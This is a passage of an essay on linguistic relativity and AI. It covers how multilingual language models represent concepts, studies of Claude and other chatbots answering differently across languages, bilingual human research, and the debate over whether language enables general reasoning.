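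Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, came closer to the comparison Whorf needed. They trained 40 small models that differed only in their training data and random starting points. The training data was either English alone or English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and Persian. The researchers then compared how the models represented English concepts.

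The researchers used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's lists of numbers to match another's as closely as possible. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell between pairs of opposites. For instance, they suggested that a bilingual model and an English-only model might place "wedding dress" at different points between "red" and "white".

English-only models with different starting points also differed from one another, so the researchers subtracted the average size of those differences. A difference between the bilingual and English-only models remained, usually largest in the middle layers. It also remained when the models had read the same amount of English, when they had trained for the same total time, and when they had read different English documents.

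The layers where other studies found that languages share the most are also where a second language changed English concepts most. These findings are compatible, because languages that share a space can affect one another through it. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a language from the effect of what its speakers write about. If Chinese texts describe brides in red, a model will learn this from them, but it could also learn it from English texts about Chinese weddings.

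A stricter test would use models trained on one language each. Researchers could translate the same collection of text into Russian and English, train several models on each version, and compare the two groups with representational similarity analysis. Both versions would cover the same subjects, and no model would have to represent two languages in one network. The collection would need to be large, because too little text can make any two languages look different.

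If the Russian models differed from the English ones no more than from each other, the shared space in multilingual models would not be just a product of learning the languages together. If the Russian models consistently placed light and dark blue further apart than the English models did, the likely cause would be the wording of the text, because its content was the same in both languages.

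## The same model asked in different languages

A model that represents much the same concepts in every language might still answer differently in each, because it has to choose words and may have learned to advise people differently depending on the language. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude expresses different values in different languages. Others have put translated questions to chatbots and found that the answers hardly change.

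### Anthropic's study of Claude's values

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* examined 309,815 conversations in which someone gave Claude a task with no single right answer, such as advising whether to take a new job. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

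A "value" here is a quality that a response expresses, such as encouragement, accuracy or brevity. The researchers began with 3,307 values from an earlier study and merged them by hand into 339. Claude then labelled each value as present or absent in each conversation, and recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

To make 339 labels manageable, the researchers looked for values that tend to occur together. Responses that express warmth are often also encouraging, for example, and less often rigorous. In the simplest version of this method, a conversation's position on an axis is a weighted sum,

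$$s_i=\sum_{j=1}^{339} w_j x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ records whether value $j$ is present in conversation $i$, and $w_j$ is positive for values at one end of the axis and negative for values at the other. The table shows the four axes and the languages in which Claude was closest to each end.

| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
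| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Candor here means being open about uncertainty and mistakes, while execution means delivering a polished, confident result. The languages differed most on this axis and on warmth and rigor. Claude joked and praised people's ideas more often in Hindi and Arabic, and challenged assumptions and asked for evidence more often in English and Russian.

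People may also want different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers mostly asked for comfort and Russian speakers for criticism, Claude could seem warmer in Hindi just by doing what users asked. The researchers therefore controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values each user expressed.

These controls can remove only the differences that the labels record. Requests for feedback on a hopeful sketch of a business and on a plan with detailed accounts could get the same label, but they call for different answers. The labels might also depend on the language, because the model that assigned them, Sonnet 4.6, may detect warmth more easily in Hindi than in Russian. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't fully rule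 it out.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after the controls. That 15% includes differences between conversations in the same language, so it doesn't measure how much language explains. For scale, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 0.38 standard deviations apart on deference and caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time.

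As for the cause, Anthropic says, "We don't yet know which properties of our training data drive these differences."

### The same questions in six languages

For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, an article in the magazine The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, some of them as requests for advice. Piper paid people to translate them from English into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then asked the chatbots GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each language.

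Most answers were very similar. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her, all of them told her it wasn't her fault.

There were exceptions. DeepSeek tried to talk a user out of attending a protest when asked in Chinese but not in English. ChatGPT gave no such warning in Chinese, so the language alone can't explain this. Asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT listed good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, which counts against a cultural explanation. Piper warns against inventing cultural explanations for what is often random variation.

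Piper concludes that Sapir–Whorf, by which Piper means linguistic determinism, is "probably false for AIs". The test is good evidence against determinism, but it could easily miss smaller effects. If a model gave an unusual answer one time in five, three attempts would miss it about half the time. Agree-or-disagree questions also don't capture differences in tone and emphasis, and Piper did find more variation in open-ended answers. Piper's results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a model can give the same advice more warmly in one language than in another.

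Psychological tests have also produced mixed results. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT's answers emphasized relationships and context more in Chinese than in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that the study covered only two models, with 4 to 12 items per task. They tested eight models on 30 to 60 items per task and found no overall effect of language, though a few models showed one on particular tasks. But they had to write new items because the original ones weren't public. In one experiment they also told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which could have removed the difference they were looking for.

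### The language of the written reasoning

Piper noticed that Claude wrote out its reasoning in English even when it answered in another language, which could explain why the answers were so alike. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested the effects of the input language and the reasoning language separately. They gave nine models 847 personal disputes from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas, each in English and Chinese, and told them to reason in one language or the other. The models then judged whether the person telling the story was in the wrong.

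Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of people the models blamed in the Reddit disputes by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The figures were almost the same for the Chinese dilemmas. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, but the considerations that affected their verdicts, such as harm and loyalty, stayed in nearly the same order of importance.

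The difference between the two effects is less clear in individual verdicts. In most models, changing the language of the reasoning reversed about as many verdicts as changing the language of the story, and in some it reversed clearly fewer. The language of the reasoning therefore seems to have pushed verdicts more consistently in one direction, while more of the reversals caused by the story's language cancelled each other out.

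One version of the instruction also told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker", which does more than set a language. Asking for Chinese reasoning with English moral standards reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, which may explain some of the leniency.

### Variation that doesn't match the speakers

If a model learns a community's moral views from the texts that community writes, asking it questions in Hindi should bring its answers closer to the views of people in India. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation.

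They used 13 questions from two international surveys, which ask people to say, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), whether actions such as cheating on taxes, divorce or political violence can be justified. They asked the model each question ten times in each language, using the surveys' own wording. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by how many people had taken the survey in each language.

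They then measured how far apart two countries were across $n$ questions,

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the countries' average answers. They did this once with the survey answers and once with the model's. Invented figures for two countries show the kind of change they found.

| Question | Survey, country A | Survey, country B | Model, country A | Model, country B |
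|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on taxes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Divorce | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Political violence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The distance between the two sets of answers is 2.94 in the survey but only 1.29 in the model. The model's answers condemn tax fraud in both languages and are similar on divorce, but they differ between the languages on political violence, where the populations agree.

The real model's answers varied by language, but they made rich Western democracies and the rest of the world look more alike than they are, mainly because its answers on subjects such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality stayed close to Western views. On political violence, the model's answers differed more between countries than the survey answers did. The model's answers matched the surveys best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

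A difference between languages is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned the outlook of their speakers. The method couldn't have preserved the differences between Mexico and Argentina, because they were among about a dozen countries and territories that used only Spanish questionnaires and so received identical scores from the model. This limit doesn't explain why Western and non-Western countries with different languages also became more alike.

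### Six possible causes

Such differences would be a case of linguistic relativity only if the grammar or vocabulary of the language itself caused them. One candidate is the choice between a familiar and a polite "you", which Hindi and Russian require and English doesn't, though Claude's style in Russian is closer to its style in English than to its style in Hindi. To isolate the effect of such a feature, researchers could train two small models on the same English text, with every "you" marked as familiar or polite in one copy, and compare the advice the models give.

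The kinds of text available in each language are a better-supported explanation. If a model learned Russian mostly from technical forums and Hindi mostly from friendly messages, it could pick up different styles that had nothing to do with grammar. To test this, researchers have to change the texts while keeping the language the same. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for politics by training Llama 2 further on Chinese state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Chinese grammar hadn't changed, so the texts must have been responsible. A similar experiment could train a model on critical reviews in Hindi and see whether its feedback became less warm.

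Claude might also be following the conversational norms of each language, since a blunt list of faults that seems helpful in one may seem rude in another. Researchers could ask Hindi-speaking and Russian-speaking advisers to comment on the same business plan and see whether their feedback differs in the same way as Claude's. They could also ask Claude in both languages for the plan's chance of success. If the estimates matched, the warmer Hindi feedback would reflect a difference in manner, not in Claude's assessment of the plan.

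The way a model answers can change a lot while the content changes little. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models 68 questions in English or Norwegian and told them which language to answer in. The table shows the average number of words in the answers.

| Language of the question | Answer in English | Answer in Norwegian |
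|---|---|---|
| English | 428 | 204 |
| Norwegian | 268 | 345 |

The answers were longest when the two languages matched, but their content was similar in all four conditions. Some Norwegian answers were short because they hit a length limit. Length matters in a study like Anthropic's because a longer answer has more room to express any given value.

Companies also train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and to have a particular character, and this training may work better in some languages than others. In Piper's test, models sometimes refused borderline questions in English and French but generally answered them in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. There is plenty of Chinese text, so a simple shortage of text doesn't explain this. Researchers could compare a model's answers in each language before and after the training. If the gap between Hindi and Russian appeared only afterwards, the training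 would be the likely cause.

When researchers write questions and translate them, the meaning can shift. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that such a shift would look exactly like an effect of language. Models can be very sensitive to such changes. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding irrelevant material to a moral question could shift models' judgements by 30% or more. Researchers can check for a translation problem by translating a question into Hindi and back into English. If the model answers the new English version as it answered the Hindi one, the wording, rather than the language, probably caused the difference. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with Google Translate and got much the same result, so their original translations are unlikely to explain it. Anthropic avoided translated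 questions by using real conversations, but the requests it compared then differed between languages.

A question in Hindi also suggests that the person asking is from India. To separate this clue from the language itself, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, added a sentence such as "I am from India" to the same dilemma in English and in the country's main language. The ten dilemmas were about matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (most focused on family and community) to 5 (most focused on the individual).

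When both versions stated the country, using the local language lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score by 0.14 and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.14. The change for GPT-5.4 could have been due to chance. Claude and Gemini received the same languages, so grammar alone can't explain why their advice moved in opposite directions. The effects are small, and the statistical evidence for them is not very strong given that the study tested three models (p = 0.017 and 0.034). Even with the country stated, the language also gives other clues about the user. An Indian who writes in Hindi may have had a different education from one who writes in English, and a model could respond to that.

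### Why bilingual people answer differently

Bilingual people also answer differently depending on the language. Scientific American's *Two Languages, Two Minds* describes a study in which Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues gave personality questions to 225 Spanish–English bilinguals. They scored as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English. The Psychologist reports that translation of the questionnaires didn't explain the difference.

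The lower agreeableness scores in Spanish were puzzling because Mexican culture places a high value on *simpatía*, which means being warm, polite and considerate. *Paradox lost* (Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and Pennebaker, 2008) attributed them to modesty, which is itself part of *simpatía*. Someone answering in Spanish may be just as kind, and think just as well of themselves, but be less willing to say they are kind.

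People may also mention different things in each language. In *Hablo Inglés y Español*, Rodríguez-Arauz, Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues (2017) asked 193 Mexican-American bilinguals to describe their personalities in both languages, about a week apart. One student wrote in English about her dedication to learning and good grades, and in Spanish about being a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend. Both descriptions can be true, and she could have believed both on both days.

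Scientific American reports that Chinese students in Hong Kong seemed more assertive and extraverted when they spoke English with an interviewer than when they spoke Cantonese. But the interviewer's ethnicity also affected how they came across, whichever language they spoke, so at least some of the change was an adjustment to the other person. Differences between languages also don't always appear. *Is personality reflected in the gestures of second language speakers?* found that 39 people in Hong Kong gave similar answers to a personality questionnaire in Chinese and English.

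Some studies have found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read the moral dilemma in a foreign language. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a combined analysis of these studies that found only a very small effect, and only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024) found similar effects for foreign languages and for regional languages that people had spoken since childhood. Both effects were stronger in less proficient speakers. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who had learned Catalan and Spanish early and spoke both very well. These results suggest that proficiency in a language matters more than its grammar.

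Researchers could test whether a language changes more than people's answers by observing what they do without speaking. For example, bilingual people could have a conversation in Spanish or English and then get a silent chance to help a stranger. If they helped more often after speaking Spanish, modesty about describing themselves couldn't be the reason, although they might still be doing what they thought a Spanish-speaking experimenter would expect.

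## Whether language makes general reasoning possible

Comparing a person's answers in Spanish and English, or a model's in Hindi and Russian, can show what difference it makes to use one language instead of another, but not what difference it makes to have a language at all. The enabling claim, that having any language makes new kinds of thought possible, could be true even if every language had the same effect.

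In 1996 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett took this claim to an extreme when he speculated that a mind with language may differ so much from a mind without it that "calling them both minds is a mistake". Charles Darwin had made a more modest claim in 1871, writing that people can no more follow a long train of thought without words, spoken or silent, than they can do a long calculation without figures or algebra.

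Another American philosopher, Jerry Fodor, defended the opposite view in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in an inborn mental code, whose symbols combine like the words of a sentence but belong to no spoken language. If so, a person speaking English or Russian is only translating thoughts they already have in the code. One of his arguments was that a child learning the word "dog" has to guess its meaning and check the guess against what people say. The child can't form the guess in a language they haven't learned yet, so they must form it in some other medium.

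The philosopher Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that language models are a counterexample to Fodor, because they learned to reason from text without starting out with an inner code for thought. A follower of Fodor could reply that the models develop such a code in their middle layers, where they represent much the same concepts in every language. But Fodor thought the code had to exist before learning began, and the models acquire theirs only through training.

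### An argument from language models

Rothschild sees the development of AI as a huge experiment in which engineers have tried many kinds of training and found out what sort of ability each one produces. His argument has three steps:

1. AI systems reason well across many different subjects only if their training included a great deal of natural language.
2. The reason is that language describes situations in a compressed, abstract form, which makes it feasible to draw conclusions about them.
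3. Language may therefore do similar work in human thinking.

Psychologists divide thinking into domains, such as number, location, physical causes and other people's aims. Rothschild uses "general reasoning" to mean combining several of these domains in a single inference. As an example, he asked GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. The model answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. The reasoning is simple, but it requires some knowledge of tables, toilet rolls and gravity.

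Rothschild answers the objection that the model has mastered only one domain, language, by imagining a system that is fluent but foolish. When someone asks it why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is perfectly grammatical but useless. Language models give much better answers, so they must have learned more than how to produce sentences.

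Systems trained without language had also done very well, but each only at its own task, such as playing go or recognising faces. Rothschild gives the example of video games, where a system needed hundreds of hours of practice on each new game, while people learn one quickly because they can use what they already know about the world.

He attributes the difference to how much language leaves out. A 30-second clip at the quality of a poor video call takes up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as all of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" needs about 200 bits as text, while fifteen seconds of video showing the theft needs about 12 million, or 60,000 times as much. The video also shows what the thief looked like and how the lock broke, but the owner doesn't need those details to conclude that they'll have to walk home.

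Leaving things out also makes prediction easier. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens chooses from 100,000 options at each step, so one token can carry at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}.$$

An image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions and can carry up to 10,000 bits. Comparing this with language exaggerates the difference, because most of those images would look like static, and each frame of a video usually looks much like the one before. Rothschild accepts that the number of options matters less than how predictable they are. Still, a model that continues a video of a street has to predict how the leaves will move as well as whether the car will stop. The leaves may fill more of the picture than the car, although a written description of the street would usually omit them.

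Rothschild claims only that language makes some inferences much easier for people, not that any kind of thought is impossible without it. Steven Pinker had argued that compression helps people talk but not think, because speech is slow while "thick cables" connect the parts of the brain. Rothschild replies that besides speeding up communication, compression makes conclusions easier to draw, even unspoken ones, because it leaves fewer details to consider.

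### Vocabulary as a collection of discoveries

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, attribute these useful abstractions to vocabulary, which contains thousands of distinctions that earlier generations found worth making. Children pick up these distinctions as they learn to talk, including many that most people would never have thought of alone.

Number words are the clearest example, since nearly everyone can learn a system for counting that hardly anyone could invent. The Pirahã, who have no number words, make errors with exact quantities, but they may also have had little reason to count, so it is hard to tell whether the missing words explain the errors. Lupyan et al. cite a 2011 study by Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues of people who lived in a society that used numbers but had no number words themselves. These people also struggled to represent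 exact quantities, which makes the missing words a more likely cause.

This qualifies Boas's argument that people would soon find words for high numbers if they needed them. A community might do so over time, but a single person who needs exact numbers probably can't create them without help.

Experiments with adults suggest that names help people learn more ordinary categories too. Lupyan et al. report that people learn to sort things into groups more easily when the groups have names, or when the things have parts that are easy to name, even if the task is otherwise the same. Because the experimenters decided who got the names, this is good evidence that the names made learning easier.

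On this account, people and language models both owe much of their intelligence to the work of others. The account also allows for linguistic relativity, since learners could acquire different abstractions from different vocabularies.

### Evidence from brain scans and aphasia

Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language transformed human life by letting people pass on knowledge, but they reject the idea that it is the medium for thinking. Their evidence centres on the language network, a set of connected areas in the left half of the brain. Researchers find it in a particular person by looking for areas that are more active when the person reads or hears sentences than during a similar task without language. The network responds to spoken, written and signed language. It responds most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to invented words such as "blunker",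 which suggests that it handles both grammar and word meanings.

The language network is barely active when people do arithmetic, solve logical problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. If people reasoned in words, it should be active during these tasks, but other networks are active instead. Pictures of events are a partial exception. In 2021 Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that these pictures did activate the language network, though less than written descriptions of the same events did. They also found that people with aphasia understood the pictures as well as anyone else, so the activity in healthy people seems to accompany their understanding without being necessary for it.

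As that example shows, a scan can reveal which areas are active during a task but not which ones the task requires. Studies of people with brain damage provide better evidence of what is required. Fedorenko and colleagues describe people who have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but can still plan, find their way around, reason about causes and work out what other people believe. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues gave a range of number problems to patients with severe grammatical difficulties, and the patients did as well as people without brain damage.

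These patients could still use numerals. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that "9" compresses a group of objects just as well as "nine" does, and that mathematics doesn't engage the language network. So exact arithmetic may require symbols but not words. A supporter of the enabling claim could answer that people usually learn what "9" means with the help of words.

Conversely, people with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome have intellectual disabilities, but their language can be close to typical, and some brain injuries damage reasoning while leaving language intact. Having language therefore doesn't guarantee the ability to reason, but this doesn't contradict Rothschild or Lupyan et al., who claim only that language helps.

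Fedorenko and colleagues also argue from the form of languages. Frequent words tend to be short, and words that belong together tend to stand close together. Both patterns make sentences easier to say and understand. Many words are ambiguous, which Chomsky took as a sign that language didn't develop for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that listeners can usually tell the meaning from context, so reusing short words saves effort. Ambiguity is harder to explain if people think in words, because someone thinking about a bank knows whether they mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money.

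Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replied that language creates thoughts and doesn't merely express them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. The patients with aphasia are a serious problem for this view, since they still have complicated thoughts after losing language. They are less of a problem for Lupyan et al., who say that language can affect thinking without being the medium in which people think.

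### Separate areas, but not necessarily independent

Lupyan et al. argue that one ability can affect another even if the two use different parts of the brain. For example, hearing a word can help people see an object they would otherwise miss, even though vision is not a form of language. They also suggest that the language areas become specialised as a person gains skill, so the separation in adults is weak evidence of how the abilities developed.

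Lupyan et al. make the same point with language models. Models develop specialised circuits for grammatical tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and probably diagnose illnesses by quite different means. Their medical ability is still related to language, since they acquired it from text.

They also cite evidence that people without working language do have difficulties. The table compares it with the evidence that Fedorenko and colleagues emphasise.

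| Group | What they can do (Fedorenko and colleagues) | What they find hard (Lupyan et al.) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf people who had little or no early exposure to language | learn mathematics, compare relations, work out chains of causes | understanding other people's minds, reasoning about space |
| Adults with aphasia | mathematics, logic, reasoning about causes and other people's beliefs | some nonverbal problems, attending to a single feature such as colour |

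The two columns are compatible because people with aphasia vary widely. Some have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in being red, while others reason normally. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas as well, which could explain such problems. If so, the patients who reason normally are the best evidence of what language is needed for, since even one clear case shows that an adult can reason without it.

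But language can help without being necessary. Verbal interference causes similar difficulty in healthy adults, so the difficulty with cherries and bricks may come at least partly from the loss of words.

Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign can go years with hardly any language, and they provide evidence about how abilities develop. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that going without language is harmful and delays some kinds of reasoning. They attribute the harm to missing information, since children learn a great deal about the world from what people tell them. This explanation is closer to their opponents' view than it sounds, because Lupyan et al. also think that children learn about the world through language, though they emphasise that children learn new ways of dividing it up as well as new facts.

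Deaf children without early language have trouble reasoning about other minds, but adults with aphasia generally don't. Lupyan et al. suggest that language helps people develop this ability, and that they can then use it without language. Language may help mainly through conversation, which gives children access to other people's thoughts, and less through grammar or vocabulary. People usually find out what others are thinking by being told, so a child who can't take part in conversations misses thousands of examples.

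Fedorenko and colleagues reply to such developmental accounts that the language network is separate from the brain areas for reasoning by about age four. They argue that this separation should not appear so early if young children's thinking relied on language. But four-year-olds have been learning language for most of their lives, so the finding doesn't settle whether their thinking relied on language before then.

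### What models inherit from text

Language models might reason well because of what people have written, not because language is a good medium for reasoning. People have watched round things roll off sloping tables for thousands of years and have often written about it, so a model trained on their descriptions doesn't have to work out for itself that round things roll. A video shows the object rolling but doesn't state the conclusion. Text is more compressed than video, and it also contains the results of human thought. Rothschild's explanation depends on the compression, but the results of human thought could account for much of the models' success. He accepts that a model can't learn a language without also learning large amounts of information that people have expressed in it.

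The example of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, has a similar difficulty. According to The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), people in debates about AI often mention her as evidence that language is the best route to machines with human intelligence. Her life does show how much someone can learn through language, but she could also feel water, smell food and climb stairs, so language was never her only source of information.

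Models can't have inherited everything as ready-made conclusions, though. Rothschild's 2024 description of language models as weak at mathematics is out of date. In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that had been open for decades, so they couldn't have copied the proofs. They could still have inherited methods, because mathematicians write down their steps as well as their results.

Mathematics shows why conclusions about language models shouldn't be applied too quickly to people. A language model learns mathematics mostly through text, but some people with severe aphasia can still do mathematics, so the same ability can evidently depend on language in quite different ways.

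A controlled experiment could help separate the effects of language's format from those of its content. Researchers could simulate a simple world of balls, ramps and boxes, then train one network on videos of it and another on automatically generated descriptions of the same events. The descriptions would be sentences such as "the red ball rolled down the ramp", with no explanations or general statements. Both networks would then predict what happens in new arrangements. If the network trained on descriptions did better, the format would be the likely reason, because its training text contained no conclusions to learn. Lupyan et al. also want researchers to compare networks trained with and without language. They predict that networks trained without it would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

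### Video models and world models

Rothschild gave examples of what would prove him wrong. One is a system with no language training that continues videos in ways that require good reasoning about causes, numbers and people's aims. Another is a system that learns new games as quickly as people do. He thought in 2024 that systems trained without language were far from doing either.

Video models have improved considerably since then. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's Veo 3 could perform many tasks it was not specifically trained for, such as picking out objects, simulating the use of tools and solving some mazes.

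Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, asked whether newer video models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, as language models do. In one test, the model had to recolour an image by an unfamiliar rule,

$$r' = 255-b,\qquad g' = g,\qquad b' = (r+128) \bmod 256,$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel, from 0 to 255. A pixel with the values 200, 50 and 100 becomes 155, 50 and 72.

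The researchers first gave Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 a complete verbal description of the rule. On average, its results were no closer to the correct image than the original was. When they added an example of a recoloured image, the error fell in 31 of the 32 prompt arrangements they tried. The example evidently gave the model something that the description had not.

Results were less consistent for visual reasoning. Examples helped with mazes and with predicting which of three containers a rolling ball would reach. On a set of 50 other reasoning tasks, the examples helped so little that the improvement could have been due to chance.

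These models come closer to the systems Rothschild thought would refute him, but they take written instructions, so their training included language. Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a model trained only on video could learn from examples in the same way.

World models challenge his explanation more directly. They learn to predict how a scene will change, and some do so without predicting every pixel. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for instance, learns from video by predicting an abstract representation of the parts it can't see. If this works well enough, such a network could learn to ignore the leaves without relying on a writer to leave them out. In a note added in May 2026, Rothschild said that world models would need discussion but probably wouldn't change his basic argument. That is reasonable for now, because world models remain much narrower than language models.

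The gap may still result from the available data. Online video is plentiful, but it rarely shows what would have happened if someone had pushed a door instead of pulling it, and it can't directly show why the person wanted to go through. Text often describes both. Rothschild himself notes that it isn't clear how best to train a system to continue videos plausibly. Until developers have tried better data and methods, the failures of systems without language are weaker evidence for his argument than the successes of systems with it.

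### Reasoning with and without written steps

Models do better when they can write out their reasoning, as we would expect if language helps them think. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI first became confident in mid-2023 that it could train models on a large scale to form their own chains of thought. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. Lupyan et al. compare this written reasoning to inner speech, and Rothschild thinks it supports his argument.

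However, the benefit may have little to do with language as such. A model normally passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces the next one. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68. Both results are then part of its input, and it only has to add them to get 408. Writing the steps gives the model more time to compute, and the text stores its results as a sheet of paper would for a person. In this example, numerals alone would work as well as words.

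Models can also reason without writing any steps. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues report that models do this better if they had lower perplexity after their initial training, meaning they were better at predicting text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gathers evidence for the same link and gives the looped transformer as an example of a design change that also helps. A looped transformer sends its internal states through the same layers more than once, so it can do more work before it writes anything.

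These unwritten steps are changes to lists of numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, used some of the same steps to find the opposite of "small" in three languages. So even a system that learned mostly from text doesn't have to do all its reasoning in words.

A model's training on text still matters, since models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything out. Some adults with aphasia may similarly reason without words while using concepts that words once helped them learn. But these adults could also have learned many of those concepts by seeing and handling things, which a model trained only on text could not do.
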